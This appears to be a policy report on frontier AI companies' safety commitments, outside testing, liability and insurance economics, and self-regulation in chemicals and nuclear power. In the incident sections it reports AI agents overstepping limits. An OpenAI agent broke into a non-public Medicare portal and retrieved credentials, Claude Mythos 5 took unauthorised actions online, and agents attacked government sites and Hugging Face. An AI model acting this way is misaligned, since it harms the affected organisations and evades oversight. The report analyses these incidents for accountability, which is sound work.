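The differences between individual promises are more informative. These counts come from the early version, so a few may have changed before publication.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
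| Establish or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Test for all the kinds of risk the commitments name | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

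Companies did best on promises that were easy or profitable to keep. For example, describing a model's abilities also advertises the model. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but the researchers found no evidence that the companies used it to give the government non-public information.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Each company could earn three points, for its cybersecurity practices, its insider-threat programme and its limits on which staff can reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. This gap is worrying because the other safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the weights.

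### What a zero means

A company could score zero because it had broken its promise, or because it had kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything, so a company could in principle have kept the other seven, published nothing, and received a very poor score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still count silence as a failing. They think it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also treats them alike, since each controls what it publishes. The researchers accept that a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three security points, which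 suggests that the others could have disclosed more without giving much away. For example, a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing how to defeat it.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but they are a much weaker measure of how many promises the companies kept. A score of 52 percent does not mean that companies broke half their promises.

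The scores can also be too generous. Watermarking, which marks pictures and sound as AI-generated, had the highest average score of any commitment, 92 percent in the early version, partly because companies without models that make pictures or sound passed automatically. Companies also kept their points even if they did something that worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Positive scores were based on the companies' own documents, which nobody had audited.

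Two scorers rated every company separately and agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. Reasonable people can differ over whether a company is "advancing privacy", and a company that wants to keep such a promise cannot know when it has done enough.

### The Seoul deadline

Outsiders can check whether companies kept one of the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework in time for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, so any signatory that had published nothing by then broke its promise. If a company published only a draft or a vague statement of principles, outsiders have to agree on whether that counts as a framework.

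Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, which is good evidence that the practice has spread. The count isn't a compliance rate, because it combines new frameworks with revisions of old ones and includes the ten months after the deadline. A rate would also need a fixed number of signatories, and the list grew after the Seoul summit.

The more important Seoul promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risk exceeds the company's own limit. An outsider would need the test results and the company's reasons for its judgements to check this. A published framework makes these easier to ask for and lets people debate whether its limits are adequate, but the company mostly keeps the results and reasons to itself.

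### What outsiders can see at each stage

How much an outsider can learn depends on how far a model has got.

| Stage | What outsiders can find out for themselves | What they usually learn only from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Traces that AI agents leave on other people's websites | When training started, what the model can do, whether safeguards were on |
| Internal use | Very little | Which unreleased models staff use, for what, and with what restrictions |
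| Testing before release | Nothing, unless the company invites them | The results, and whether anyone raised objections |
| Release | How the public version behaves | How versions with restricted access or weaker safeguards behave |
| Incident | Whatever the victim notices in its own records | Whose agent it was, what it was trying to do, who else it affected |

Outsiders can detect some of what models do in training, because developers have let those models use the internet, but they may need the developer to confirm whose models they saw. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found agents that seemed to come from OpenAI making a crude, unsuccessful attack on a web page of the US Department of Education. Transluce also noticed unusual activity on the sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five state governments, but it could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according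 to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. OpenAI separately confirmed that one of its tools had visited federal sites and said that it had retrieved only public information.

The largest gap in oversight is companies' internal use of their own models. Many safety promises take effect when a company is about to release a model, so they may never apply to a model it does not plan to release. Such a model can still do harm, as Australia found.

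Once a model is public, thousands of people can try to break it and compare its behaviour with the developer's description. Outside scrutiny works best at this stage, but it comes late, and companies increasingly limit who can use the most dangerous models.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Testing by government institutes is the main way outsiders have examined frontier models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has been one of the leading testers, but its access depends on the companies' agreement. Until September 2026, Anthropic had never left it out of testing before a release.

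Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company declined to submit the model to the UK institute before the launch, although it gave access to similar organisations in the United States. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and the institute did test that model before its release.

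The institute had just shown why its access was useful. In August, it reported that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic replied that the test had deliberately been run with internet access and without the model's safety restrictions, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Both statements can be true, and the public learned more from the two together than it would have from either alone.

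Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. It declined to comment, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* in the Russian-language outlet Minval Politika, and had not replied to IT Pro by publication. The closest thing to an explanation is its access policy, which restricted Mythos 5.1 to a limited number of vetted organisations, all in the United States for the time being. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, but gave no date.

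There is a plausible reason for such caution. In June, the US government had temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after officials found a jailbreak, and Anthropic had withdrawn the models worldwide for several weeks. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to leave the institute out this time, though Minval Politika adds that nobody had confirmed this. If they were right, the episode is evidence more of the US government's control over frontier models than of Anthropic's willingness to accept scrutiny. Outsiders cannot check whether they were right, so they cannot tell whether to blame the company.

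People outside the approved group could still examine Claude Fable 5.1, which Dünya describes as built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with stricter protections in cybersecurity and biology. But Mythos 5.1 is most dangerous in those two fields. Testing Fable shows how well its protections hold but reveals little about what the model can do when they are relaxed.

It is hard to say that Anthropic broke a promise. The White House commitments required testing by outside experts without specifying which ones, and American organisations had access. Under the Seoul commitments, companies take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and Anthropic is American. The British institute could therefore lose access to the model without Anthropic breaching either set of commitments.

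The exclusion may not have been a one-off. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports on 25 September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. American testers may be just as capable, but people elsewhere would then depend on what a foreign government and company decided to tell them.

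### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and continued searching there. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports this account from OpenAI, which also said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

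Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next almost hour by hour. The main dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
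| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that is meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

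Australia heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded what its own agent had done. It found out only because the July attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look back through what it called "billions" of runs. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least another 29 days before Australia did. A promise to report incidents promptly would have helped only with this second delay, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The first delay called for better monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since introduced and which it says would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once.

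The government also lost time. The email went unread for a day and a half and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI probably contributed to the delay by sending it to a public tip-off address.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. It had also treated the breach as a technical matter. While OpenAI investigated, the portal's weakness remained open to anyone else who found it, and Services Australia could have begun repairs with very little information. OpenAI had some reason to wait, since a hasty warning can be wrong and a company that has just found one breach may be busy looking for others. It eventually notified more than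 100 organisations. Kwon soon stopped defending the delay and said the lesson was that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had already apologised for the breach and for its response.

Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering damaging information that it could probably have kept to itself. The most troubling part is that if victims cannot notice a breach, the number of known incidents depends on how carefully companies search and how honestly they report the results. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches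 of Australian government sites. That may well be true, but only Anthropic has the transcripts.

Companies' accounts can also change. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. But the later account relayed by IT-Online includes credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Services Australia could examine its own server, but it could not examine the agent's record to see which version was right.

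Once again, it is hard to identify a broken promise, because OpenAI's White House commitment to share information about risks with governments had no deadline and no rule about whom to contact. Kwon told the hearing that the company had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

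Public embarrassment improved OpenAI's behaviour, at least for a while. Shortly before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

### Voluntary promises, or only vague ones?

A defender of voluntary commitments can argue that this record mostly reflects bad drafting. On that view, companies promised things nobody could measure and appointed nobody to measure them, so the next step is to write better promises. Wang and colleagues lean this way in their recommendations. They want each commitment to state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want companies to publish proof, for instance in a report six months after signing. Commitments should differ by kind of company, they argue, since a firm that mostly builds on other people's models has few weights to guard.

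Much of the evidence fits this view. If OpenAI had promised to warn affected governments within three days of discovering a breach, everyone would agree that it broke that promise in August, and it might well have tried harder to keep it. The 48-hour notification suggests that the company could have met such a deadline.

The results for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws in a company's systems, are harder to explain away. A company that offers a bounty has every reason to advertise it, because an unknown bounty attracts no reports. The promise is also concrete, fairly cheap and easy to check. Yet eight of the 16 companies got no credit for it in the early version of the study. Some of them may have thought that the promise hardly applied to their business. Still, the ease of checking was evidently not enough to make half of the signatories show that they had kept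 the promise, when nobody was checking at the time and they faced no penalty for missing the target.

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment even when it is precisely worded and checked by outsiders. Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly clear, but the company dropped it in February 2026. The UK institute was a competent outside checker, but it lost access to a model without anyone breaking a rule. Voluntary arrangements can therefore work for years and then end when they become inconvenient for the company or its government. Making them last requires an obligation that the company cannot cancel alone, such as a law or a contract with the tester.

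None of this proves that laws would do better. When Wang and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence comparing voluntary and mandatory policies because both were so recent, and a vague law without inspectors could fail much as a vague promise does. The evidence is strongest against promises that only the company can check. There is less evidence about specific, independently monitored promises because the companies have made so few of them. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September 2026 could provide a fairer test if they are free to publish their findings and the companies cannot dismiss them for doing so.

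## Why a company's chosen level of safety can fall short of the public's

Independent checks can show whether a company meets its own safety standard, but that standard may be too low because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Courts can make the company pay for some of this damage, but only up to the value of what it owns.

### A delay that pays for society but not for the company

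This example uses invented figures. A developer has a model ready for release that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $1,000 billion of damage. Delaying the release to improve the model's safeguards would reduce the chance to 0.1 percent but cost the company $5 billion. The company is worth $300 billion, all of which it would lose in a disaster.

The delay lowers the chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points. On average this saves society $9 billion (0.9 percent of $1,000 billion), more than the delay costs. But it saves the company only $2.7 billion (0.9 percent of $300 billion), less than the delay costs, so the company releases the model at once. The company has no rival in this example and has estimated the risk correctly. It skips the delay only because it would not have to pay for the other $700 billion of damage.

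Now suppose the few months of delay also deprive users of $6 billion in benefits beyond what they would have paid for the model. The delay then costs society $11 billion in total and saves only $9 billion, so an immediate release is better for society too.

The answer also changes with the estimate of the risk. In this table, the delay always cuts the risk tenfold, and the other figures, including the $6 billion of lost benefits, stay the same.

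| Chance of disaster without the delay | Society's saving from the delay | Company's saving | Better for society | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4.5 billion | $1.35 billion | Release | Releases |
| 1% | $9 billion | $2.7 billion | Release | Releases |
| 1.5% | $13.5 billion | $4.05 billion | Delay | Releases |
| 2% | $18 billion | $5.4 billion | Delay | Delays |

The company makes the wrong choice only if the initial chance of disaster is between about 1.2 and 1.9 percent, a narrow range. But if the disaster were ten times as large, the range would stretch from about 0.12 to 1.9 percent, because the company could still lose only $300 billion. A company can also be too careful. If it were worth $700 billion and the chance were 1 percent, it would delay because waiting would save it $6.3 billion, although society would be better off getting the model sooner.

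Nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk in frontier AI, so regulators and companies cannot use this kind of calculation to determine whether a particular release is too early. The case for outside standards is strongest for the largest disasters, where the company would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the general form of the argument. Let x be a company's spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses that level of care.

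If the company's assets y are smaller than h, it is "judgment proof": it cannot pay in full. A company that cares only about its average result then minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions of dollars of losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on making it safe.

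A company's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Suppose a court would treat releasing the model without the delay as negligent. By waiting, the company would then avoid any liability and save $3 billion on average (1 percent of $300 billion), compared with $2.7 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore gives the company a slightly stronger incentive to take care, as Shavell finds more generally, but the saving is still less than the $5 billion cost of the delay. A company that meets the court's standard also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has too little reason to consider whether it should release such models at all.

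Safety regulation instead requires precautions before anything goes wrong. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

Developers currently know much more about their models than any government does. This favours liability over regulation, because a regulator that misunderstands the risk may demand expensive precautions that achieve little. But developers don't know the risk well either. Their tests of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, for example, rely on proxies. A law can also narrow the gap in knowledge by giving a regulator access to the models and test results.

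Whether a company could pay for the harm it causes depends on the company and the size of the claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups probably couldn't. He is unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. He concludes, to his surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's most important distortion. OpenAI's valuation has since risen a great deal, which strengthens his conclusion for a claim of that size. But the damage in the example above is fifty times larger. Very few companies could pay for a disaster on that scale, and liability could not work at all after human extinction because no one would be alive to sue.

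Companies may escape lawsuits for harm they cause, which is quite a strong reason to favour regulation. Australia might never have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not reported it, and victims cannot sue over harm they don't know about. If a terrorist built a weapon with a model's help, the victims would have to show which model gave the advice and that the advice made a difference. Trout adds that courts would struggle to hold any one developer responsible for harm that arises when many AI agents interact.

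The administrative cost of a rule depends on how many companies it covers. Inspectors must be paid every year, whereas courts become involved only after something has gone wrong. But there are few frontier developers, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the damage they could cause. Inspecting thousands of small companies in the same way would be much harder to justify.

A company that causes a catastrophe might escape being sued or be unable to pay for all the harm. This makes a good case for regulating catastrophic risks, even though regulators know less than companies do. Liability looks better for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, because the harm is small enough for the company to pay for and the victim usually knows whom to blame.

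A government can also combine liability with safety regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulators have imperfect information, and liability is weakened by the chance that companies won't be sued or can't pay. Adding liability to regulation gives a developer a reason to take useful precautions that the regulator overlooked.

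### Insurance and wider liability

Compulsory insurance could in theory solve the problem of limited assets. Suppose the company in the example had to insure itself against the full $1,000 billion. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the delay and $1 billion with it. The delay would cost the company $5 billion but save it $9 billion in premiums, so it would choose to wait.

Companies are unlikely to buy this much cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would not bear if uninsured. In Shavell's example, someone has $30,000 and could become liable for $100,000. For that person, such losses would account for 70% of the premium for full cover.

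Making insurance compulsory helps only if insurers can tell how careful the company is. If the delay doesn't change the premium, the company has no reason to wait. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million of assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy. Because the policy protects the utility's own money, the utility may skip safety inspections and staff training that it would otherwise have paid for, so a badly designed insurance requirement can make an activity more dangerous.

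The other problem is that the insurance cover is too small. If the AI company had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $300 billion, the delay would save it $2.88 billion instead of $2.7 billion, which is still far too little. Existing policies help little with catastrophes because, according to Trout, they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

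Trout's case for insurance rests more on what insurers do to reduce risk than on how much they pay out. An insurer can audit its customers, fund safety research and refuse cover to a company that ignores its advice. He would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that owned its insurer would be checking itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research. His proposal could create a capable private inspector, but it is still a form of binding regulation because a law would have to make developers buy the insurance.

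Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as the parent of the company that caused the harm. This works if those parties have assets of their own and can influence the company's decisions. A government could instead require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude small companies that could afford to pay for the average harm they cause. Criminal penalties could deter executives who have little fear of bankruptcy, though imprisonment is also costly to society.

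### Customers and reputation

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that companies already have strong commercial reasons to be safe, and Trout agrees that this is true for many kinds of accident. Businesses hesitate to use a model for important work if it invents facts, so a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. In such cases, safety is part of the product's quality, and competition improves it.

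Trout thinks this pressure is much weaker for rare catastrophes. A customer who uses a model to write software doesn't get better software when the developer makes it harder for a terrorist to build a weapon. Customers also can't easily tell whether such a precaution works, because the disaster it prevents would probably not have happened that year anyway. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

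Reputation matters most for accidents that a company survives, as OpenAI survived its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the company in the example expects a disaster to destroy all of its value, including its reputation, so fear of bad publicity does not change its calculation. For the company to wait, customers would have to reward the delay itself with more than $2.3 billion of extra business. That is possible, particularly if large customers insist on independent safety checks, but they would need to be able to see the extra safety they were paying for.

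A serious accident at one AI company could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear power industry. Each developer therefore benefits from its rivals' precautions and has a reason to leave the expensive precautions to them.

Company leaders care about more than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Their beliefs about the technology and their wish to shape its future may matter more. These motives could make them more careful than the example suggests, or less. Overconfidence is a danger even among well-intentioned people. If several developers honestly estimate the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to go ahead first, and its estimate may be low because of a mistake.

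### The risk that good policies would leave

In his 2023 defence of responsible scaling policies, Christiano roughly estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clearer signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, so that a developer would either manage the danger or pause. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends on those warnings arriving in time and on developers acting on them.

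Even so, he wrote, people could reasonably complain that it is not "responsible" for private companies to cause a 1 percent risk of extinction. He added that a more pessimistic person might put the risk of global catastrophe at 10 percent or more even if every developer had a very good policy.

With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. Extinction would kill the developers too, so their interests are closer to the public's than in the example with the $300 billion company. But if the technology succeeded, they would gain far more money and influence than other people. Someone may reasonably accept a 1 percent risk of death for a large enough reward, but that does not entitle them to accept it for everyone else.

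Other estimates of the starting risk are higher. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to the Associated Press. Cutting that tenfold would leave 2.5 percent, although his phrase may include outcomes less severe than extinction. But people who think the starting risk is one in a million can accept all of Christiano's argument and still find voluntary policies sufficient.

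A high remaining risk does not by itself justify stopping development. Christiano thought a lasting and well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further but would be costly and politically difficult. He expected good policies to achieve most of the reduction in risk. A rule that allowed no risk might harm the people it was meant to protect, since AI could save lives by improving medicine.

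### Limits for reactors and aircraft

In some industries, regulators have put numbers on the risk they will tolerate. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one damaged core per century, and most such accidents would not cause mass deaths.

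American and European aviation regulators require any single system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft that flies 90,000 hours in its lifetime would then have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having that particular failure.

These limits use different units and cover much smaller disasters than human extinction, so they can't be converted into a limit for AI. Still, it would be strange to accept a much higher probability of a much worse outcome unless the benefits were also much greater. This supports Christiano's view that a 1 percent risk is too high for companies to impose on their own authority.

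Engineers can work with such small numbers because they know a lot about the parts. If each of two cooling pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts. If a flood could disable both, engineers have to add that risk separately, and it may be much larger. They can check many of the figures against decades of operating records.

AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. They cannot yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to its internal workings. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw, so having copies check each other may provide little protection. People who want to misuse the model keep looking for new ways around its safeguards. A developer is usually selling a new model by the time it has much experience with the previous one.

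Testing alone cannot easily fill the gap. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses. A developer with millions of transcripts can do this for common, harmless mistakes. For a catastrophe, the trials would also have to closely resemble the real situation, including determined attackers and access to real systems, and nobody can safely run millions of trials like that.

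A regulator could still adopt a numerical limit on the probability of disaster as a goal. But a precise figure from a developer today would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions, so for now the regulator would have to enforce the limit through indirect requirements, such as secure storage for the weights of any model that passes a capability threshold. It could tighten or relax these requirements as estimates improve.

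### What the public says it wants

In a September 2026 survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

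Respondents also rated how important various goals should be for the US government. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) emphasises two of these goals, ensuring that AI stays under human control and protecting workers. About eight in ten respondents called each of them "extremely" or "very" important. Only about half rated promoting technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

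Respondents could rate several goals very important without choosing among them, and most also gave that rating to growing the economy. The gap between eight in ten for human control and about half for innovation is more informative than either number alone. It suggests that many Americans would choose more caution than a company trying to release its next model quickly would. A question about whether AI is moving too fast is weaker evidence, because people may say yes out of concern for their jobs, which stricter safety tests would do little to protect.

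A poll cited in Lawfare comes closer to measuring the trade-off. It found that 80 percent of US adults believe the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows as a result. But someone who would accept a three-month delay might reject a five-year one, particularly if they were waiting for a medical treatment. Neither poll measured how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return for which benefits. The polls support Christiano's claim that the public should demand more safety than companies would choose, but they give a regulator little help in deciding how much more.

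## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Companies that would each choose too little safety on their own can try to hold one another to a higher standard. The American chemical and nuclear industries both tried this after disasters, with very different results. In American aviation, the government writes the rules but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, which seemed to work well until two Boeing airliners crashed.

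### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

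Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the codes required companies to set up procedures but not to achieve particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

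A company could therefore join for the reputation without improving. Dirty companies had the most to gain from looking clean, so they had a reason to join (economists call this adverse selection). Once they had joined and public pressure had eased, they could make less effort (moral hazard). After an accident, a member could also cite the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Supporters hoped members would improve anyway, because they would learn from better-run companies and their executives would be embarrassed to lag behind.

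King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a register of emissions that US law requires plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Chemical companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped more among non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

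The finding that members did worse is uncertain. Members may, for instance, have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, and so looked dirtier relative to non-members than they were. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so without non-members for comparison, the programme could easily have looked successful.

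Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 to separate the effect of membership in the programme from the kind of company that joins. In an earlier draft, they illustrated one of their methods with Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause. This reasoning fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

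Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft of the paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, showed no reduction on average and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some of the tests.

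The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. A plausible explanation is that companies already want to prevent explosions, which destroy their own equipment and stop production, so they follow good advice on how to do it, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Trout makes a similar distinction in AI between ordinary accidents and rare catastrophes.

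The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small improvement.

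The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors check. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, they check whether a company has the required management system and follows its own policies. A company with unambitious policies can therefore pass. An audit that only checked an AI developer against its own safety framework would have the same weakness.

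### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. James Ellis used to run INPO, so he knows it well but is not neutral. He writes in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that all 26 US nuclear utilities belonged to it at the time and funded it through dues, but that it did not lobby for them.

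About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work, examines maintenance and training, and compares the plant with the best in the industry, which is a higher standard than the legal minimum. Each plant receives a numerical grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn each other's results at an annual meeting, where those with poor grades have to face peers who understand what the grades mean.

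A poor grade from INPO also raises a plant's insurance rates. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the utilities set up INPO because they realised they were effectively insuring each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute, so one badly run plant is a financial risk to them all.

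The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and gives INPO much of the credit for the change that followed. The title refers to the utilities' shared fate, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant.

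Rees did not think that peer pressure worked alone. In a passage that King and Lenox cite, he calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's inspector, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO can usually keep its criticism private because the utilities know the commission may step in if they ignore it.

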